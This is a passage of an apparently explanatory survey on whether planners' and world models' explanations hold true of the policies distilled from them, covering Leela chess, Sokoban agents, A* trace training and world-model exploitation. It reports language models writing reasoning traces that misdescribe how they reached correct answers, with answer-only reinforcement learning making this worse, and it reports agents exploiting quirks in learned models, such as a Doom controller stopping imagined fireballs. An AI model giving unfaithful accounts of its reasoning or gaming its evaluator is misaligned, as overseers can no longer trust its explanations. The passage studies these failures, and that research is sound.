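To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, they changed the activations directly. Using 10,000 positions from ordinary games, they calculated the direction of change in the activations that would strengthen the preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations after layer 13 in the opposite direction, by half the activations' average size. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the setting. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.5%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

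This makes a preference for safe play a likely cause of the forgetting, but with steering the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved. Steering makes aggressive moves more likely, and these are often the answer in puzzles. Of the forgotten solutions, 98.3% begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues considered whether their safety features were merely stand-ins for these types of move. Three of the four features steered the network better than that explanation would predict, though the fourth did only slightly better. The researchers don't yet know how the network implements the preference.

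The steering tests also used puzzles rather than whole games. The network that Miłosz and colleagues trained on puzzles alone got better at puzzles and much worse at chess, so a more aggressive Leela could easily lose more games than it wins.

### What the search would have taught

A distilled policy can make a mistake because the planner makes the same mistake, because the training objective is wrong, or because the policy failed to learn from the planner's output. To find out which was the cause, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training data on each forgotten puzzle, with its original settings. In the resulting training targets, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the policy the correct moves, but the positions most likely never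 came up in training. The error lies in how the policy generalised from the positions it was trained on.

The table compares the target with the last two layers. The loss is the cross-entropy that Leela's training tries to reduce.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Correct move in the training target (mean) | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Correct move after the last layer but one (median) | 26.2% | 46.9% |
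| Correct move after the final layer (median) | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Loss after the last layer but one | 1.716 | 1.026 |
| Loss after the final layer | 2.223 | 0.523 |

The final layer raises the loss by 0.507 on forgotten puzzles and lowers it by 0.503 on solved ones. Solved puzzles are nearly three times as common in these two sets, so the final layer lowers the average loss, even on difficult tactical positions. Its preference usually helps but does harm on the forgotten puzzles, which is a known weakness of amortised optimisation in rare situations.

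In normal use, Leela's search corrects most of these mistakes, but a policy that runs without search doesn't get these corrections. The engine plays the correct move in 54% of the forgotten puzzles with 8 positions per search, 92% with 128, and 99% with 2,048.

Finding a working look-ahead mechanism inside a policy is therefore not enough to explain its move. In a forgotten puzzle, an inspector could use the world model to justify the sacrifice and find the relevant future moves inside the network, but the network plays a different move. The best available causal explanation of that move is a preference for safety. Sandmann and colleagues saw forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but they ran the steering and look-ahead tests on only one network. All the networks they studied play chess.

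### Planning without a planner to copy

Leela's look-ahead need not be a copy of the search that trained it, because the network learned only from the search's results. Some networks have also learned to plan without any planner to imitate. The best-studied examples play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network that learns the game by trial and error, without an explicit world model. It runs its three layers three times before each action. Giving it extra time to compute before its first move raises its solve rate by 4.7%, which suggests that it uses that time for computation that helps solve the puzzle.

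In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. They trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the picture of the board, so the network had computed something a simple classifier couldn't get from the board itself. The predicted pushes usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In one example, the agent started to form a short route, found that it was blocked and replaced it with a longer one. The researchers could also steer the agent by editing its plans.

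Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a DRC network makes these plans. Its memory consists of 96 grids, or *channels*, laid out like the board. In 59 of them, a high value on a square generally means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. When they erased what these channels carried over from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still caused a 41.3% drop, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. Changing the values in the box-movement channels made the agent take a different action in 86.3% of trials.

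The weights that connect these channels extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can replace it. The weights encode how each push changes a box's position, so the network has learned part of a world model by trial and error. Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to change what the agent could do. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. They found similar structures in four other networks they had trained separately.

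This is a more complete account than anyone has given for Leela, but Sokoban is an easier case. Each push affects only neighbouring squares, and the network's grids match the board, which gives it a natural place to store a plan. Even here, 21 of the channels have no clear interpretation.

A network's internal plan may also differ from the plan an outside planner would make. Leela's tree search works forwards from the current position, while the Sokoban agent builds its paths from both ends. An outside planner and the agent might both push a box to the right, but start different routes to different targets by doing so. The planner's route would justify the push, but it would give the wrong reason for the agent's choice and would predict the agent's next push poorly. In Sokoban, an inspector can check for this difference by reading the agent's route from its channels and comparing it with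 the planner's.

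## Are explanations drawn from the planner or its model true of the policy?

Researchers could read the Sokoban agent's plan from its channels because the network stores it in a convenient form and they had studied that network closely. Most people who want to know why a system did something will have to rely on other explanations. An outside tool can use the world model to explain the action, or engineers can train the network to write out the planner's steps before it answers. Either explanation can be accurate about the world but still misdescribe how the policy chose its action.

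### Picturing the situation the agent needed

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate tool built for DreamerV3, whose policy is trained on imagined experience and acts without search. Suppose a household robot walks past a cupboard its owner wanted opened. An ordinary world model can predict what would have happened if the robot had opened it, but the owner probably knows that already. The tool instead generates a picture of the situation in which the robot would supposedly have opened the cupboard. The owner can't retrain the robot, but can compare the picture with the real room and perhaps move something.

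The tool works in three steps:

1. The user names the action *a* that they expected.
2. The ordinary, forward world model predicts the situation *s*′ that this action would have led to.
3. A *reverse world model* takes *s*′ and *a* and generates an earlier situation *s* from which the action would have led there.

Singh and colleagues train the reverse model alongside the forward one, on the same recorded experience. They reverse the order of each stretch of play, remove the rewards, and pair each image with the action that came just before it. The reverse model then learns to reconstruct the previous image.

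This procedure never runs the policy in the generated situation to see what it would do. The policy affects the picture only through the recorded experience, and Bayes' rule shows how:

*P*(*s* | *s*′, *a*) ∝ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *P*(*a* | *s*) × *P*(*s*)

The first factor on the right is the chance that the action leads from *s* to *s*′. The second is how often the agent took the action in *s*, and the third is how common *s* is in the records. Only the second depends directly on the agent's choices, and the recorded choices include those of earlier, half-trained versions of the policy.

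Suppose the student at the junction with two doors had learned by trial and error. Its records include 1,000 visits to risky red doors, where it went left 100 times while still learning, and 200 visits to safe unpainted doors, where it went left 180 times. If both kinds of door open onto the same sort of room, a reverse model given "left" and that room should generate a risky red door 36% of the time (100 out of 280), even though the finished student always goes right at such a door.

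The other 64% of the pictures would show a safe, unpainted door, where the student does go left. But the real door is both risky and red, so the owner can't tell from the picture whether the risk or the paint made the difference. Singh and colleagues note that the reverse model generates situations within the range of its training data. They see this as a strength because the agent trained on the same data, but it also means that features that always appeared together in training will appear together in the pictures.

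### What the user study measured

Singh and colleagues tested the pictures on 70 people recruited online, who watched videos of an agent trying to make coffee in a version of the survival game Crafter. The recipes used odd ingredients such as lava so that participants could not work out the answer from common sense. In each of four scenarios, the experimenters had changed one thing about the agent's surroundings, and the agent went wrong. Participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

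All participants saw the video and four snapshots from it, including one of the moment when the agent left the best path. Each snapshot came with a picture from the reverse model for 37 participants, but not for the other 33.

| What the experimenters changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object the recipe needed | 86% | 33% |
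| Blocked an object the recipe needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object the recipe needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 64.86% | 26.52% |

The group with pictures also reported more satisfaction, more trust in the agent and less mental effort, and took about the same time. The pictures helped people find the change. Because the experimenters had changed only one thing, a correct answer also identified what had made the agent fail.

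But this is weak evidence that the pictures were true of the policy. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in a single fixed layout so that it would fail when something changed. A picture of the situation the agent "needed" was therefore likely to look much like the usual layout. A screenshot taken before the change might have helped the other group just as much, and it would not have required a reverse model.

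A direct test would be to start the agent in the generated situation and check whether it takes the expected action. Singh and colleagues don't report one. They suggest that people could use the pictures to control an agent by rearranging its surroundings, but say they did not study this directly.

In the scenario with the unnecessary object, the agent went wrong when the object was missing, perhaps because it had come to use it as a landmark. A planner with an accurate model of the recipe would have no reason to use the object. The agent's reliance on it looks like a shortcut, and an explanation based on what the recipe requires would leave it out. Participants also did worst in this scenario, even with the pictures.

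### What the stored values leave out

People often explain an action by its intended outcome, as in "the taxi turned left to pick up a passenger." Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that this kind of explanation cannot in general be recovered from an agent after training. Their argument concerns agents that learn a value for each action. A stored value of 4 for the junction's left door could come from a guaranteed reward of 4, or from a 90% chance of 10 and a 10% chance of −50, so the value alone does not show which outcomes the agent expected.

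Yau and colleagues give an example with two routes from the same starting point, each worth 2. The starting point's value is also 2, so one can't tell from it which route the agent had learned to expect. They conclude that when a task has several equally good policies, no method can reliably reconstruct the expected outcomes from the values.

An inspector with a world model can run the policy forward in the model to see where it goes. This shows what is likely to happen, but the agent's values may be based on something else. Suppose an agent has tried the risky left door ten times and lost twice. Its average reward there is (8 × 10 − 2 × 50) / 10 = −2, so it goes right. The planner also goes right, because it calculates that left is worth 4 and right is worth 5. The world model justifies the agent's choice, but "left is worth 4" is the wrong explanation for it, because the agent values left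 at −2. If the right door paid only 3, the planner would go left, but the agent would still go right.

Yau and colleagues found a case like this in blackjack. An agent trained on a small, fixed set of experience tended to stop drawing cards too early, because drawing another card led to going bust more often in that sample than it does in the actual game.

They could see this because they had recorded the outcomes during training. Their method keeps a *belief map*, *H*, alongside the values. The two updates have the same form:

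*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

*H*(*s*, *a*) ← *H*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[**1**(*s*, *a*) + *γH*(*s*′, *a*′) − *H*(*s*, *a*)]

*r* is the reward, *a*′ is the best next action according to the current values, and *α* sets how far each experience shifts the estimate. The first line adds up expected rewards. The second adds up expected visits, because it replaces the reward with a marker, **1**(*s*, *a*), for the state and action just visited. If both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action, multiplying each expected visit count by its reward and summing the results gives exactly the stored value. After the ten tries at the left door, the map would contain 0.8 for the gain and 0.2 for the loss, which gives a value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2.

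The guarantee holds for tables but not for deep networks, which start from random weights. Yau and colleagues also trained networks to produce belief maps for a pole-balancing task and a taxi game. The maps looked sensible, but Yau and colleagues warn that such a map could attribute the wrong intention to an agent. They say they are not trying to explain the internal computations that produce a value.

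The same idea could help with a planner's score table. The designers of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system, could have stored the predicted chances of a near-collision and of an alert beside each score. In the earlier worked example, this would have shown that the score of −10 for doing nothing came from a one-in-four chance of a much worse situation. But the record would describe the table, and the 45 networks learned only the table's scores. Training them to output the record too would not guarantee that they used it to choose an advisory.

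*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in a way that doesn't require a training record. An agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once it also guaranteed that outcome. If a robot surgeon operates and the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death, because withholding surgery would not be just as good if it guaranteed the same death. By this definition, the planner at the junction goes right in order to get 5, since a guaranteed 5 on the left would be just as good. The original student gets 5 too, but "to get the 5" poorly describes what it is doing, because it would keep going right at a red door even if the left side guaranteed 6.

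### A network that writes out its search

The policies discussed so far learned from a planner's results without its steps. Engineers can also include the steps in the training data, so that the network writes out a search before giving its answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used A\*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, for this because a computer can check every line the network writes.

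A\* gives each cell *n* of a maze the score *f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*), where *g* is the number of steps taken to reach the cell and *h* is the number of steps it would take to get from there to the goal if there were no walls. The algorithm keeps an *open list* of cells it has found but not yet explored. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score from this list, moves it to the *closed list*, and adds its neighbours to the open list.

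Suppose the start is at (0, 0) and the goal is at (2, 0). A\* closes the start and opens (1, 0), with a score of 1 + 1 = 2, and (0, 1), with a score of 1 + 3 = 4. It then closes (1, 0), which opens the goal with a score of 2 + 0 = 2, and closes the goal without exploring (0, 1). Because *h* never overestimates the remaining distance, A\* finds the shortest path.

A *trace* lists these operations in order, with the coordinates and both costs for each cell. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a validator that replays a trace line by line. It rejects the trace if, for example, a step enters a wall or closes a cell that is not on the open list. It also rejects the trace if the network's final path, or plan, differs from the path the trace leads to.

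They trained language models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each 30 by 30 cells. The models used the design of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, but had only about 380 million because their vocabulary was smaller. One model learned from mazes without loops and another from grids with randomly placed walls. A plan counted as correct if it reached the goal legally, even if it wasn't the shortest.

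| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct plans | Correct plans with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | Same kind | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Loop-free | Loop-free, with long corridors | 54.0% | 92.0% |
| Random walls | Same kind | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | Loop-free | 40.8% | 89.0% |

On familiar mazes, nearly one in five of the second model's correct plans followed a trace that was not a valid A\* search for that plan. Those traces could not be correct accounts of how the network found the path.

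The validator rejects a whole trace if one step is wrong, so we would expect longer traces to fail more often. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 loop-free mazes whose traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, and tested it on mazes with shorter and longer traces too. On new mazes within the training range, 87.9% of its correct plans had valid traces. At the same error rate per token, about 81% would have been valid for traces of 3,500 to 4,000 tokens and 78% for those of 4,000 to 4,500, but the actual figures were 61.7% and 51.8%. For traces under 1,000 tokens, 93.2% were valid, compared with an expected 97% or so. The traces apparently became less reliable outside the training range for reasons other than length.

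Some invalid traces contain no search mistakes. In 8.2% of all the loop-free model's responses across five kinds of test maze, the trace followed the rules of A\* but led to a different path from the one in the plan. A person who checked only the trace would find a good justification for a plan the model did not give.

Trace length was also a poor guide to problem difficulty. On familiar loop-free mazes, longer searches by A\* usually went with longer traces from the model, but on the random-wall mazes the correlation was only 0.02. When a model trained on loop-free mazes was tested on 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, it solved only five, often after writing extremely long traces.

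### Traces from the wrong maze

If the network benefits from a trace because it contains a search of the maze, then training on searches of other mazes should help little. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by shuffling the traces between problems, so that each training example contained a maze, an A\* search of an unrelated maze, and the correct plan for the first maze.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
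|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | Same kind | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Loop-free | Loop-free, with long corridors | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Random walls | Same kind | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Caves carved by a random walk | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace, but they often found more correct plans. They also did far better than a model trained on loop-free mazes and their plans without traces, which solved 10.0% of mazes of the same kind. A second random initialisation of the random-wall models gave the same ranking.

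Mixing correct and swapped traces was worse than using only one kind, with accuracy falling as swapped traces were added to the training data and rising again as they came to dominate. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters rather than meaning. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that the extra text may act as a learned addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, though they call this speculative. Writing a trace might also simply give the network more computation before it outputs a plan.

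These results show that a trace can improve a model's answers without describing the problem, but a model trained on correct traces may still use what it writes. A correct trace contains the path, and copying it may be easier than working it out separately. A model trained on swapped traces cannot copy the path, so it has to learn another method.

To find out which method the normally trained model uses, a tester could edit its trace just before it writes the plan. If the plan changed to match the edited trace, the trace would be part of what causes the plan. Valmeekam and colleagues changed the training data instead, which shows what kind of trace a model needs to learn, but not how a particular trace affects the plan once the model is trained.

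### Rewarding only the right answer

Developers often follow this kind of training with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and a program rewards it for correct answers, usually ignoring the trace. Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO, a common version of this method, to their four models, using 10,000 new mazes of the kind each had trained on.

| Model | Correct plans, before → after | Valid traces among correct plans, before → after |
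|---|---|---|
| Loop-free, correct traces | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| Loop-free, swapped traces | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

The danger is clearest in the third row, where the share of all test mazes with both a correct plan and a valid trace fell from about 46% to 39% after the extra training. On at least some mazes, the training must have replaced a valid trace with an invalid one or lost the correct plan. So the lower rate of valid traces cannot be due only to newly solved mazes with bad traces. Extra training does not always have this effect, since the loop-free model's traces in the first row remained almost entirely valid.

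All four models would look better after this training if they were scored on answers alone. A developer who wants to use the trace as an explanation has to measure its validity separately.

### Larger models and other problems

Small models trained only on mazes may not be representative. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 loop-free mazes with the A\* steps written in English.

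| Test mazes | Plans only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Loop-free, with long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Caves | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Random walls | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

The differences between these results and the earlier ones seem important, though Valmeekam and colleagues describe the two sets as largely consistent. Training on correct traces worked better than training on swapped traces for every kind of maze, and swapped traces were usually slightly worse than no traces. On the loop-free mazes, every correct plan from the model trained on correct traces also had a valid trace. That share fell to 33.7% in the caves and 6.6% with random walls. Valmeekam and colleagues caution that the model's original training may have included maze problems, which would help explain why it did so well with plans alone.

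*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) also finds that the content of traces matters. It uses artificial grade-school maths problems whose steps a program can check. On problems that needed more steps than those in training, models trained on correct traces did far better than models trained on swapped or heavily shuffled ones. But the traces still became less reliable on longer problems. With 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers had an invalid trace, compared with 31.6% with 23 operations. Half of the invalid traces at 23 operations passed every check of their form and arithmetic, so they would look convincing to anyone who didn't check whether the steps fitted the problem.

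The claim that a trace's meaning makes no difference to performance therefore looks too general. The finding that correct answers can follow invalid traces has held up better. In the maths experiment and most of the maze experiments, invalid traces became more common among correct answers as problems became less like the training data. On these less familiar problems, people also have the most reason to ask for an explanation. The small model trained on random walls was an exception, whose correct plans had valid traces somewhat more often on unfamiliar mazes than on familiar ones.

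A formal validator can partly solve this problem. A valid trace justifies the plan whether or not the network used it, and the user knows not to rely on an invalid one. Ordinary written reasoning rarely has such a validator. Kambhampati and colleagues report that showing people a model's reasoning, or a summary of it, made them more likely to accept its answers even when the answers were wrong. They recommend checking the answer itself. Their claim is that users can't depend on written reasoning, not that it never has a meaning people can interpret.

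### Useful fictions

People also give reasons for their actions that played no part in producing them. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that this can be useful. In his account, a person who *rationalizes* an action they have already taken constructs the beliefs and desires that would have made it rational, and then adopts them. The result, which he calls a "useful fiction", is false as an account of the action, but the beliefs may well be true, because habits, instincts and social customs often contain useful information.

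One of his examples is a person who recoils from a snake by instinct and concludes that snakes are dangerous. The belief did not cause the recoil, but it is true, and the person can now use it to plan a safer route. The inference roughly follows Bayes' rule, in which a belief becomes more probable if it would explain the action and was already plausible. "Snakes shoot crossbows" would explain the recoil just as well as "snakes bite", but it is much less plausible.

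Habits are a harder case, because the experience that formed a habit should also have informed the person's beliefs. Cushman replies that people may have forgotten the details of that experience, or never noticed them, while keeping the habit. A habit can also suggest a useful intermediate goal. A tennis player who habitually runs to the net after serving might work out that this puts the opponent under pressure, and start planning ways to do that.

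The same reasoning applies to the student at the junction. A visitor who sees it go right at every red door, and assumes it is weighing the payoffs, will conclude that red doors are risky. This is true in the original building, although the student has never weighed anything. The planner's knowledge of the risks shaped the student's habit, so the visitor has recovered some of that knowledge. After the painters come, the same inference will lead the visitor to avoid safe red doors.

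*Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) argues that Cushman goes too far in claiming that rationalizations are mostly right on average, and that their benefits depend on the domain. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, questions how strong the evidence for the phenomenon is. Cushman accepts that rationalization will sometimes mislead people, and his argument depends on the underlying habits being good. For a distilled policy, we can check whether those habits are good by measuring the policy's regret in the world model.

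In Cushman's account, rationalization helps a person who lacks information that their habit contains. With a distilled policy, the planner's world model usually contained the information first, so inferring reasons from the policy and adding them to the model will often contribute nothing new and may add the policy's mistakes. A human observer who doesn't know the model can gain much more from a rationalization. For example, a chess player can learn why a sacrifice works from a line that Stockfish calculates, even if Leela's network chose the sacrifice for another reason.

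A justification is also enough when someone only needs to decide whether to accept a particular action. If accurate equations of motion show that a turn will keep two aircraft apart, the pilot can safely follow the network's advice to turn without knowing how the network arrived at it. Testers can also use a justification as a hypothesis about the policy's own reasons and check it by changing the payoffs without changing the paint.

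## What can a check show if the world model or the planner is wrong?

The pilot in that example can trust the turn only because the equations of motion are accurate. Most of the tests described so far similarly depend on an accurate world model, because they compare the policy with the model and don't check the model against the world. The proofs about ACAS Xu, for example, assume that the intruder holds a steady course.

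Suppose the designers of the junction's world model put the chance of loss behind the risky left door at 1 in 100, when it is really 1 in 10. In the model, the left door is then worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4 on average, so the planner goes left. A perfectly distilled student also goes left. It agrees fully with the planner and has no regret in the model, but its real average return is 4, compared with 5 for the right door. The earlier student, which goes right at every red door, has a regret of 4.4 in this model but actually gets the better return of 5, and training it to match the planner more closely would make it perform worse.

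As with stale models, how closely a policy matches its world model is no evidence of how accurately the model represents the world. A planner can also choose badly with a good model, and a policy that copies the planner faithfully will copy its bad choices.

### Imaginary fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in a paper also called *World Models*, gave an early example of the second gap. Their agent played a level of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs from across a room. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. They trained a network on 10,000 recorded rounds of random play to predict the next compressed image and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside these predictions.

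In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the world model's simulated monsters from firing, or that put out fireballs as they formed. These tricks had no equivalent in the real game. The controller had access to the model's internal state, which they compare to letting a player read the game engine's memory. *AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 paper that retells the case, describes the agent as optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

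To make cheating harder, Ha and Schmidhuber raised the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its predictions are. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the imagined game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
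| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller got 99% of the maximum score in its model but did no better in the real game than random moves, which scored 210. The monsters in the model never fired at this setting, whatever the agent did, because the model got stuck generating futures in which no fireball forms. An inspector who measured the controller's regret in this model would find almost none.

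More randomness made the exploits less reliable, but too much made the imagined game too hard to learn from. As the temperature rose, the imagined scores fell steadily, while the real scores climbed to a peak at 1.15 and then dropped. Ha and Schmidhuber could therefore find the best temperature only by playing the real game.

### Plans that work only in the model

A model with few errors can still be unsafe to plan with, since the planner picks the action with the highest predicted value, which may be one the model overrates. Suppose a model correctly assigns a value of 5 to 99 of the 100 doors in a corridor, but wrongly assigns 8 to the last door, which has nothing behind it. A tester who samples doors at random will find the model right 99% of the time, but the planner will choose the last door every time. A search that considers more actions will come across more good ones and more overrated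 ones.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens to planners that use learned models of images. In one task, an agent has to get through a door in a wall between two rooms. Like PlaNet, the planner refines its plan over repeated rounds, here 30. In each round it compares 300 action sequences and favours those whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal. Tian and colleagues executed the plan after every round to see whether it worked. The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds and then fell to 39% after 30, although the predicted outcome kept getting closer to the goal. After 60 rounds, the success rate was 28%.

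They call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that it will reach the goal and it doesn't. The name comes from images that someone has altered to fool a classifier. A planner's *adversarial rate* is

(problems solved after some round but failed by the final plan) / (problems solved after some round)

On the wall task, the search found a working plan at some point for 122 of the 148 problems, but the final plan failed on 64 of those 122 (52%). Across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, this rate ranged from 0% to 68%, and it was at least 14% in seven of them.

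A low rate doesn't mean a planner is good, because the calculation leaves out problems the planner never solved. A plan that worked once by luck also counts as a solution that the search then lost. Still, the test shows that the planner often found a working plan and then replaced it with a worse one, which a final success rate can't show. The model's predicted distance from the goal barely distinguished failed plans from successful ones, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

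Tian and colleagues propose a repair, the *round-trip check*, which compares each plan's actions with its predicted results. A second, small network estimates what action would lead from one predicted state to the next. If a plan's actions total 5 units of movement to the right, but the predicted states look like the result of moving 2, the planner penalizes the mismatch. In these models, each predicted step covers five actions, and many different sets of five lead to the same place, so the check compares only their sum.

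With the check, success on the wall task rose from 39% to 76%. With a second planner and a different model, it rose from 56% to 94%. On a task in which a robot arm moves a cube and can replan as it goes, success rose from 70% to 81%. The check added between 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time and worked without retraining the world model.

These gains are large for a repair that takes so little effort, but the check only tests whether a prediction is consistent with the plan's actions, not whether it is true. If the model wrongly predicted that a locked door would open, the predicted movement through the doorway could still match the planned actions. The second network also learns from the same data as the world model. On the wall task, that data contained position labels that disagreed with the images, and the adversarial plans exploited the discrepancy. The check worked well against this particular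 fault, reaching 76%, close to the 82% achieved by retraining the model on corrected labels.

### World models written as programs

A world model can also be an ordinary computer program, which people can read and test line by line. In several recent projects, a language model writes the program from a description of the rules. The planner then searches with the program, whose predictions don't drift over a long sequence as a neural network's often do.

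Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) tested this in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, using a simple simulation of a software team that can ship features, fix bugs or tidy its code. The score after 12 steps is the number of features shipped, minus the number of bugs, minus half the accumulated "debt" of untidy code.

| How the agent chose its actions | Score |
|---|---|
| Planning three steps ahead with the true rules | 7.5 |
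| Planning three steps ahead with the verified program | 7.5 |
| A simple heuristic without a model | 5.0 |
| Random actions (average of five runs) | 3.8 |
| Planning two steps ahead with a language model's predictions | 0.0 |

The last row suggests that a bad model can be worse than none, but false predictions may not be the only reason for the score of 0.0. Planning with the language model was so slow that it was limited to two steps ahead. Schwoebel and colleagues also warn that their software assumed nothing had changed whenever it couldn't parse one of the model's replies as a state of the simulation. If every action is predicted to change nothing, the planner has no basis for choosing between them. The score therefore reflects both false predictions and badly formatted ones, and they hadn't recorded the number of each. They argue that the conclusion holds either way. That may be right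 about the setup as a whole, but it doesn't show how much harm the false predictions did.

A "verified" program can still have the wrong rules. Schwoebel and colleagues accept a program if it has the right form and runs on a set of test states without breaking conditions that its designer has declared, such as a rule that a queue can't have a negative length. A second language model can also review the program, but that doesn't prove the rules are right either. When the team used a small language model to write the programs, the tests accepted every one, though none was correct in all its branches.

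A world model can also predict recorded experience correctly and still be wrong about other cases. In the same simulation, a method that memorised 10,000 transitions reproduced all eight test sequences exactly, but was right on only 30% of test cases chosen to cover every rule. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, makes the same point about agents that write a program for an unfamiliar puzzle game and check it by replaying their past moves. Replay can show that the program is wrong, but a program that passes may still fail in situations the agent hasn't seen. Replay can still be useful. The agent version with replay checks came first in all four of Rodionov's main comparisons, sometimes narrowly, though it also had other tools that may have helped.

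### A rule that random play almost never reaches

A world model written as a program can score perfectly on a test of randomly sampled moves and still contain a mistake that loses games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows this with a small chess-like game. Under an added rule, the side with more pieces wins if neither side has captured the other's general after 100 moves, counting each player's turn as one move. A language model writes the program, and the test compares it with the true game on every move of about 40 random games.

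Random players usually make mistakes that end the game quickly, so the added rule decides only 2.5% of their games. Competent players survive longer and reach the limit far more often. The paper reports that the rule decides about half of competent games, which is hard to reconcile with its own counts, where only 28% to 43% of those games reached the limit. Even the lowest count is several times the rate for random play.

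As with the simulated flights, a sample with no failures can't rule out a rare one. The chance that this rule never comes up in 40 random games is 0.975⁴⁰, or about 36%, and in that case a program that leaves the rule out would agree with the true game on every sampled move. About 180 random games would bring that chance below 1%.

Aguilar Martín measured the harm by pitting a planner whose copy of the game lacked the rule against the same planner with the true game. Counting a draw as half a win, the planner with the faulty copy won 40.4% of 2,400 games, compared with 49.5% when both sides had the true game. The missing rule therefore lowered its score by about 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 11.7). A program without the rule was still correct in over 98% of the states its planner visited, but the few it got wrong were the ones that decided the game.

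That experiment used a handwritten copy. In a second experiment, a language model wrote 20 programs from a description that left out the rule. Nine passed the test, all in cases where the rule had not come up in the sampled games. Planners using those nine won 34.5% of their games. The larger loss may reflect other small faults in the programs. With the full description, all 20 programs passed and their planners won 47.1%.

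Aguilar Martín also proves that the drop in the planner's win rate can't exceed the probability that its search queries the faulty part of the model at least once during a game. Until that happens, the faulty model returns the same results as the true one, so the planner makes the same moves with either. Accuracy on random games is therefore a poor guide to the harm, because random play can put almost all of its tests on parts of the model that the planner's search doesn't use.

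Showing the language model examples of the missing rule did not solve the problem. In 120 runs, with up to 200 sample games at a time and new ones after each correction, it never wrote a program that included the rule. It also left the rule out in 12 further runs where the error messages showed the correct result beside the program's own. When given the rule in words, the model implemented it correctly on the first attempt. These runs used only GPT-5.4 models, so a stronger model may well do better. But if neither the description nor the sampled games contain the rule, the games give no model a reason to add it.

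A complete check is possible when a game is small enough to list every state. Aguilar Martín compared a written program for noughts and crosses with the true game on all 16,167 possible moves and found no error that could affect a planner. The larger games have too many states to list, so they have no such guarantee.

A policy distilled from a planner that used the faulty program would inherit the program's error. The policy could match the planner's move in every position, and an inspector could use the program to justify each move, while the policy lost real games because of a rule that was missing from the program and unknown to the inspector.

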